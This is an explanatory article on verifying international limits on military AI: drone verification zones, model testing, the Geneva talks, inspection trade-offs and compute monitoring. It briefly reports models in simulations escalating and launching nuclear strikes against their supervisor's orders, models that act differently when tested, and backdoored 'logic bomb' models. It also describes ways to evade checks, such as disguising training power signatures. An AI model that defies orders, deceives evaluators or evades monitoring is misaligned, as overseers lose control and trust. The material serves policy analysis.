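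Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. The convention that bans them has gone decades without a working verification system. Help Net Security's June 2026 article *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* attributes this to the number of countries involved, the spread of research skills and the overlap between civilian and military work. All three also apply to cyber weapons.

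The chemical precedent also fails for cyber weapons, because an inspector can sample one chemical shell without affecting the rest of the stockpile, but reading an exploit can make every copy useless. Better instruments and more patience would not change that. Military AI may be easier to inspect, at least where the AI is part of a machine that an inspector can walk around.

### Verification zones

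Before Mittelsteadt's paper, many experts assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software to check whether AI controlled it, because any unread part might contain a hidden program that could fire the weapon. Armed forces would never hand over all that code, and inspectors might not understand it even if they received it.

Mittelsteadt proposes narrowing what inspectors have to verify. A treaty might forbid AI to control one function, such as firing a weapon, and allow it everywhere else. Inspectors would then only need to prove that no AI could control that function.

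To make this possible, engineers would divide the machine into two kinds of area. A *verification zone* contains the regulated function, and inspectors may examine its code and hardware. A *quarantine zone* contains anything the owner wants to keep secret. Inspectors never look inside it and assume that it is full of AI. The engineers have to keep commands from the quarantine zone out of the verification zone. They could leave out any physical connection between the two, or they could build a *checkpoint*, a small piece of software that every incoming command has to pass through and that accepts only certain commands from certain sources.

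Mittelsteadt uses the example of an armed drone under a rule that a human must release every weapon. With a few details added, the inspection might go like this. The two states agree that the weapon-release system is a verification zone, while navigation, image recognition and fuel management stay in quarantine. The inspector reads the release system's code, which should be fairly short, to confirm that it contains no AI, and then traces every wire and data link leading into it. The navigation AI may send target coordinates through the checkpoint, but a command to fire must carry the human operator's cryptographic key. The drone passes if nothing else can trigger the release.

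The inspector can therefore learn something important about the drone without seeing how it navigates or recognises a tank. But Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system secret and proposes to treat it as a black box. An operating system generally has power over every program that runs on it, so an AI hidden there could alter the checkpoint or imitate its output, even on the day of the inspection. A software checkpoint is therefore convincing only if it runs on a separate computer that the inspector can examine completely. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current weapons may be too interconnected for this separation, and expects designers to introduce it gradually in new models.

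### How the drone could cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to install new software after the inspector leaves. One update could remove the checkpoint from every drone in the fleet.

This also undermines random sampling, a basic method of arms control inspection. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and has secretly modified 50 of them. An inspector who examines 45 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one modified drone. If the modifications were physical, that risk of detection would be a strong deterrent, since changing hundreds of machines back and forth takes time and workshops. With software, the state can leave all 1,000 unmodified until the inspection is over and modify them all the same evening.

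The remote link is a deeper problem. The command to fire reaches the drone by radio, and the checkpoint can confirm that the command carries the right key but not that a person sent it. If an AI at the ground station has the key, the drone will accept its commands, even if the inspector correctly found that no AI on board can fire. To rule this out, the verification zone would have to include the ground station, and then whatever network gives the station its orders.

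Recent diplomacy has made that boundary harder to draw. In September 2026 government experts in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers any combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested parts that the weapon needs in order to work. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, explains that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may attack it, and that the machines doing each job can change with the circumstances. The combination that counts as the weapon may not exist until the moment of the attack, so an inspector who visits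 a hangar would see only pieces of it.

An owner can also bypass the checkpoint by wiring a second computer, on a small circuit board, to the release mechanism. An inspector might find the board by opening the drone, but the owner could install it after the visit or keep a stock of boards for wartime.

Even a drone that nobody has tampered with might defeat the purpose of the rule. The AI could choose the target and present it to an operator who has three seconds to approve it and always does. Mittelsteadt's inspection would not reveal how little thought the operator gives the decision, because it only shows where the command to fire comes from.

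### Checks that continue after the visit

Mittelsteadt proposed several tools for use after an inspection. The inspector could compute a hash of the code in the verification zone and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A device on the drone could also compute the hash at intervals and broadcast it, so monitors would know within hours if someone had changed the code.

Hashing is mathematically sound, but the state under inspection owns the device and could cheat by keeping a copy of the approved code, hashing that, and running something different. To prevent this, the device would have to read the memory that the weapon actually uses, and both sides would have to trust the device's hardware. Legitimate updates are also a problem, because fixing a harmless bug changes the hash as completely as installing an AI. Inspectors would have to check every update, or they would soon be unable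 to treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

Another tool uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off when they run code. A sensor would record the drone's normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed, without reading any code. Mittelsteadt cites research, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that detected malicious software in this way more than 99 percent of the time. That research dealt with outsiders who had broken into a device, whereas a treaty monitor would face the device's owner, who could study the sensor, choose code that resembled the old code and shield the parts that did not. Ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers also change the signal, and all three are likely to affect an armed drone.

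The crudest check is to look for AI chips. In 2021, Mittelsteadt expected most AI systems to use specialised chips within five years, which would make this check easier. But ordinary processors could already run AI in small drones, though more slowly, and many phone and laptop processors now have AI circuits built in. An inspector who finds no powerful chip in a large aircraft learns something about what it can do on its own, but with a good radio link the aircraft could use a powerful chip located elsewhere.

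Mittelsteadt presented all of these as possibilities for engineers to investigate. Together they would make cheating harder, and they might meet Nitze's standard when applied to a large, self-contained weapon that rarely changes. They would be much less effective on cheap drones that depend on a network and receive new software every week.

### Testing what a model does

An AI model that advises commanders or assigns tasks to drones may have no single function that inspectors can isolate. They could instead put the model in simulated situations and watch what it does.

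Tests of this kind can prove that a model is capable of bad behaviour. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers gave five models, including GPT-4, the role of national decision-makers in simulations of cyberattacks and invasions. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of twelve models, some, including models with greater reasoning ability, launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These were commercial models in invented scenarios, and all of them are now old, so the results are a poor guide to any system in military use. However, a few runs were enough to show that such behaviour was possible.

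Proving that a model will behave well is much harder. If a model has probability p of breaking the rule in a given situation, it has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests. When it passes all of them and n is large, inspectors can rule out with 95 percent confidence only values of p above roughly 3/n, because a model with a higher p would have had less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score.

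After 3,000 tests without a failure, inspectors can conclude that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. If the armed forces then use the model for 10,000 decisions in a war, as many as ten violations would be consistent with that perfect score. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble the war. It does not cover situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as a new kind of jamming or an enemy who feeds the system false data.

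The results also depend on the testers' effort and the tools they give the model, as with the hacking tests of Mythos Preview. A state that wants to pass will not volunteer its best set-up. Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A dishonest owner could also train a model to follow the rules until it receives a secret signal, like a logic bomb, which is malicious code that stays dormant until something triggers it.

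Examining the model's internal workings would avoid some of these problems, but the science is not ready for this. According to Help Net Security, attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand have not yet produced findings that the whole field accepts.

The article therefore suggests that states first agree on what to share, which could include weights, code, training data and logs, with protections so that nobody has to hand over everything. It also suggests monitoring the computing power used for military AI. Shared logs could help investigate an incident. Behavioural testing is weak evidence of what a rival's system will do in the next war unless inspectors can choose the tests, use the real system and confirm that the same version later goes into service.

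### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on these weapons. Many states wanted to turn it into a treaty at the convention's review conference in November. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. On October 29, 163 countries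 voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

On November 21 the conference gave the experts two years to draft an "international instrument", but it did not agree to negotiate a treaty and postponed deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss hosts called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules.

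The drafts have concentrated on what states should do with their own weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from that December, contains no procedure for one state to check another. It calls for each state to review the legality of its weapons, test them in realistic simulations and have its own system for investigating incidents. It encourages states to exchange information about these legal reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

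One clause of that draft would let a state keep autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures, and the state would have to destroy them afterwards. Arms control treaties often have such exceptions, and inspectors usually count the weapons a state keeps, but this draft does not assign anyone to do so.

Negotiators do not seem to have added verification to the text later. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC welcomed requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It wanted to add two provisions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In September the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the final version for diplomats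 preparing the conference. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, his summary covered the definition, the laws of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but did not mention inspections or any other form of verification.

Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced the removal of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If that view prevailed, inspectors would have no common standard, because a drone that gives its operator three seconds to press an approval button might satisfy one country's rules and violate another's.

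An agreement without verification would not be unusual. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight, although the 1990s alone produced 17 new ones with independent verification. Rules about a state's own conduct can still be worthwhile, since a government that tests its weapons properly is less likely to kill civilians by mistake. But they give a rival little reassurance, because it would have to take the test results on trust. Legal scholars have drafted a convention on autonomous weapons with national declarations and surprise inspections, but a single government could keep such provisions out of the text due in 2028 because of the consensus rule in Geneva.

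## Why can the inspection that reassures a rival also endanger the state inspected?

A government that keeps its promises may still refuse inspections, because inspectors looking for banned weapons can also learn how to attack the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the *transparency-security trade-off* and consider it the main reason states so seldom agree to limit arms. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their arms.

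Coe and Vaynman find that fear of cheating, the reason usually given, does not fully explain why rivals fail to agree on arms limits, because a state can let its rival inspect it. If inspection did no harm, the two could agree on enough of it to expose any cheating, however tempting, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

### The model in numbers

In the model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. If B arms successfully, it can demand more from A in their disputes, so without a deal A may attack or build up its own forces. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A makes concessions in return. A's satellites and spies give it some chance, t, of detecting a secret weapons programme, and B can raise that chance by admitting inspectors.

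A secret programme costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to B than being caught and punished, while the end of the deal costs B the concessions, worth S. The deal ends if the programme succeeds, because B then reveals its new weapon in order to bargain with it. It also ends if the programme fails but A detects it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, B has no reason to cheat if

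[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

B also has to be safe from A. The value of a war to A, W(t), rises with t, because inspectors come home with information that helps an attack. Suppose the two states are dividing a total value T, and B could get R by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. B will not accept less than R, so the deal can give A at most T − R. A will honour it only if

W(t) ≤ T − R.

B's temptation to cheat therefore sets a minimum for t, and A's temptation to attack sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

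Suppose that λ = 0.2, k = 1, G = 40 and S = 10. A then needs at least a 62.5 percent chance of catching a secret programme. If T = 100 and R = 45, the deal can give A at most 55. Suppose also that war is worth 40 to A before A learns anything from monitoring.

| Value of war to A, W(t) | Most monitoring that is safe for B | Levels of t that allow a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (monitoring gives no military advantage) | No limit | 0.625 and above |
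| 40 + 20t | 0.75 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 40 + 30t | 0.5 | None |

In the last row, B can safely allow monitoring that catches half of all secret programmes, but A needs monitoring that catches nearly two-thirds. The figures are invented, and S and G are held fixed, although in the full model both can change with the amount of monitoring.

The minimum share of attempts that A must catch also depends on how quickly B could arm. If a secret programme had a 10 percent chance of success instead of 20, A would need to catch only about 22 percent, and might manage that without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in this way than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and hard to mistake for civilian vessels.

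### Warships, palaces and a missile factory

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that built airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Governments knew that inspections could solve this problem, since Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain would not accept inspections at home. Some of its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want to reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried partly that France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

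Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces, which were plausible hiding places, were also his homes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam's officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

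The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This conclusion depends on their view that the weapons were the main reason for American hostility. If Washington wanted Saddam gone in any case, a perfect inspection might only have removed the public justification for war.

Talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s ended better, with a treaty in 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The treaty allowed much narrower access, even though negotiators understood that the Soviets might be able to hide some violations. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem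 and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections, deciding that their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

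### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability, as before, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how deeply a technology is built into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and they will see many other secrets in the process if the technology is highly integrated.

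| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military form easy to recognise | Missiles in silos: satellites could check the limits | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military form hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel plants: states accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

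Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the *dead zone*. They placed 24 military technologies in the table and compared each with its arms control record.

Missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets over time. In 1964, when the two still looked alike, the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers and asked to inspect both kinds of launch site. The Soviets refused the inspections. After the missiles moved into silos, Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe instead cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised how different the rockets and launch sites had become. Satellites improved at around the same time as these differences emerged, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

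Inspection reveals less when a technology is not integrated with the rest of a state's military and industry, as nuclear fuel plants show. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. Most states admitted inspectors because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about tanks, aircraft or ordinary factories. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but mentioned no military danger beyond the nuclear programme.

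Biotechnology is just as hard to recognise and much more widely used, so inspectors looking for weapons might see many commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it still has no working verification system. Satellites entered the zone in the 1970s, as their military and commercial uses multiplied. Crewed missions also turned to space stations, which involved many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks on those weapons failed.

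### Does AI belong there?

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, but it is not among their cases. They also excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as stealth, and they describe AI as one of these. States had little to gain from limiting most of the excluded technologies, so the lack of treaties on them is weak evidence about whether verification was the obstacle.

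In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail. Nuclear inspectors can stay within a separate industry, but AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. That access could reveal weaknesses in many weapons and give foreign companies trade secrets.

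Some AI development is easy to see because training large models takes big data centres. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same data centre may serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A photograph can therefore confirm that a data centre exists and suggest how big it is, but it cannot show what the chips are doing. To find out, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, records of use, network traffic and details of the training. These would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work.

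The dead zone therefore applies more to the uses of AI than to the buildings. A limit on the size of training runs should need less intrusive inspection than a ban on military uses, but a rival would also learn less about what a model can do.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was more hopeful about rules that apply only to training on large numbers of specialised chips. Nearly all states have revealed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons, so states may tolerate disclosing the locations of data centres. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, although earlier systems missed secret facilities and Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Baker's optimism depends on engineers finding affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing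 the data on them.

Governments could also make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set standards for doing so.

### Better sensors can make agreement harder

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better sensors help arms control depends on whether they need the host country's permission. A satellite needs no permission and would be taking pictures anyway, so using those pictures to check a treaty creates no new danger for the country below. But if a monitoring tool works only with the host's consent, the host needs proof that it collects nothing extra. Vaynman calls this *demonstrable control*.

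The state being inspected can largely control what a fixed camera reveals, because the two sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. Human inspectors are harder to control, since they will remember what they saw even if the host confiscates their notes. A swarm of small drones could leave its agreed route. AI is harder still to control, because the host cannot know what a rival's software might infer by combining a routine inspection record with other intelligence. The rival could reassure the host only by revealing how the software works, which is itself a secret. Vaynman suspects that cameras and human eyes will remain the main tools of inspection, because both sides understand how much they can reveal.

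In the model, better analysis lets A reach the same t with less access, which makes a deal easier. But it also raises W, because A learns more that is useful in war from the access it has. Vaynman expected AI to make agreements less likely overall, but this was a forecast, since no arms control system explicitly used AI for monitoring at the time. AI has improved greatly since 2021, which probably strengthens both effects. Daley adds that a host must also consider what future systems could extract from the data it hands over today.

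### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley uses this dispute to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

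Science could not settle how many inspections to allow, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 tremors go unexplained in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test about 28 percent of the time, and seven would about 55 percent of the time. Better seismology could improve these odds, but an American president would still have to judge whether a 28 percent risk of exposure would deter Moscow, and Khrushchev would still have to judge whether a treaty was worth four more visits by possible spies.

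The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The agreement they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Technical doubts can also be politically useful. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban could assume this would be easy and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. Supporters could stress how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that the muffling effect was real but that neither side's standard of proof followed from the physics.

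Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare any AI training run above a certain amount of compute. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without stopping that progress. Suppose China hands over less data because it fears the records will reveal how its laboratories work. The United States is then less sure that China has declared every run. American opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases China's fear of spying. The same could happen with the roles reversed. Better AI analysis can speed up this feedback loop because it makes each piece of data more revealing.

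Daley's loop is plausible, but no AI treaty has yet tested it. The missile talks of the 1980s show that states can escape it. American officials reduced their demands once they imagined Soviet inspectors in their own factories. That restraint might be weaker if one country had far more to hide than the other.

The argument also assumes that both countries want an agreement. Daley acknowledges that a state with a large and lasting lead in AI would have little reason to give its rival warning. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that, in arms control generally, adversaries have to be open to a deal before the technical problem of enforcing it matters.

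### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

If inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, t could rise without raising W, as in the first row of the model's table. Daley calls the property that would allow this *filterability*. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore other information would not be enough.

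An older idea is to use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could work in principle, but both sides have to trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep spies out. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

Nuclear scientists have tried to design measurements that filter out secret information. In *template verification*, inspectors compare a warhead with another that they already accept as genuine, and learn only whether the two match. Researchers have demonstrated a version in which a metal foil scrambles the measurements, so that inspectors can compare the results without seeing the design. But *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that many of these measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove they hold no secrets. It proposes replacing the digital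 electronics that both sides would otherwise have to trust.

For AI, the mathematical ideal is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A laboratory could in principle prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without showing anyone the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that in early 2025 the leading version of such proofs still required an enormous amount of extra computation and did not hide a model's architecture. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof that a model was run correctly, which takes less computation but reveals some information about the model.

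Other designs use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an auditing program runs in this environment and issues a certificate with its verdict. Outsiders can check that the certificate applies to a particular piece of software without seeing the code. A developer could not forge a certificate without breaking the hardware's security, but could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A treaty would need to specify which audits a state must run and publish.

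*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside the protected environment to answer questions about private code. The system limits the number of questions and how much the answers can reveal, so that nobody can reconstruct the code from them. In tests, the auditor correctly told compliant code from code that broke the rules. The results depend heavily on the auditor's ability, and in one mode the company that supplies the AI model sees some of the private data.

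These results are encouraging for a company that wants to satisfy a regulator or a buyer. A state that wanted to cheat would be a much tougher opponent. It would have physical control of the chips and could employ engineers to take them apart. It could write code to fool the auditor, or train its secret model in an undeclared data centre, which no certificate from a declared site can rule out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says rivals would find it difficult to trust existing chips. It describes a data centre that both sides trust, where staff would repeat a small part of a declared training run and report only whether the result matched. The staff might have limited contact with the outside world to prevent leaks. The paper estimates that this would take one to six years to develop. It is unclear how well the method would withstand cheating,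 because a false training record might lead to the same model weights.

Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole system could do the same against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would protect only the information that passed through it. An intelligence service could still combine the bare fact of compliance with satellite images, hiring records and its spies' reports.

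Vaynman and Daley recommend that rivals develop and test monitoring tools together, so that each side knows what the tools can reveal. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that timetable and proposes short rounds of testing that measure both what a system detects and what it leaks, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

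## Can computing power be monitored in place of the capability itself?

Most proposals for checking AI agreements concentrate on computing power because it is the hardest part of AI to hide. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about a kilowatt including its share of the server's power, and nearly all of this becomes heat that cooling equipment has to remove. The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

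According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state could cheat by doing unreported work in a data centre that inspectors know about or by building one that they don't. A state that cheats will pick whichever is easier, so monitoring has to cover both. The study deals only with large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What it can prove | How ready it is |
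|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Factory output, sales records, spot checks | Who has the chips and where | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Images and electricity data | That a large site exists, and its rough size | Works now for large sites |
| Inspection of declared sites | Chip counts, building plans, camera footage | That the declared chips are there | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods; needs a treaty |
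| Chips or devices that record use | Signed logs, network traffic, power readings | What the chips did, or how much | Early designs and simulations |
| Re-running samples of work | Model weights, code and data | That the declared work gives the declared result | Needs a small data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Potentially any violation | Could start soon; reliability unknown |

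### Counting chips and finding buildings

To build an inventory, inspectors would record each new chip at the factory, then check random samples over the years to confirm that the chips were still where their owners said. Chips already on the market are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through public sources, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

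The inventory also requires cooperation from every country that makes chips. A count of Nvidia's sales would leave out Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image-recognition program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. However, owners may also hide sites deliberately,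 and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity data can reveal much smaller sites. A utility can compare the power leaving a substation with the total on its customers' meters, and an unexplained gap suggests theft. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and this method helped the utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 H100s with their cooling. A group of AI chips with its own meter would be conspicuous even if it stole no power, because it runs day and night, while most businesses close.

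Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data and leaves out sites that generate their own power. This approach suits a government looking for illegal computing within its own borders, but a government trying to deceive a foreign rival could falsify its grid data or build a private power plant.

### Checking a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, compare the rooms with the building plans and leave cameras behind. But nobody can tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Verification is harder still if the site also does military or ordinary computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping AI data centres apart from both, and estimates that preparing such a rule would take one to two years.

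Getting permission to inspect may be harder than doing the inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at about 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. The researchers attribute the high scores mainly to political conditions, such as two rivals having equal reason to demand strict checks. They expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to obtain than regular reports.

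The chips could keep their own records. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This would reveal more about the chip's work than any outside measurement. However, the inspected state controls the chips and may have designed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 flaws that researchers found in such security features from Intel and AMD in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

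Inspectors could instead attach network taps, separate devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that captures everything entering and leaving a data centre, which would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work. The tap would not stop the work itself, and users could still hide messages in the free-form requests they send to a model. Taps between individual chips would show far more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware to fit them.

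A power meter is simpler. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who judged each one separately would get about three false alarms a day at each site.

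The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle, which hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute readings. When the program combined a day's readings, it still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, so these results still need testing at one. Other machines with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. A permitted training run has the same rhythm as a forbidden one, so inspectors also need a way to check what the operator claims to be training.

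They could do that by repeating random segments of the run in the jointly trusted data centre described earlier. If one segment in 100 were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. However, in 2025 researchers had no complete defence against forged training records.

Inspectors cannot find undeclared work by repeating the declared work. To look for it, they would add up the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken and compare the total with the power readings. A large gap would suggest that some chips were doing something else, but a small gap could be measurement error.

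### People who might talk

Whistleblowers could expose any of these tricks, and a programme to support them needs no new hardware. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. To encourage whistleblowers, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings with inspectors. But a government could pick a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and the team can get smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

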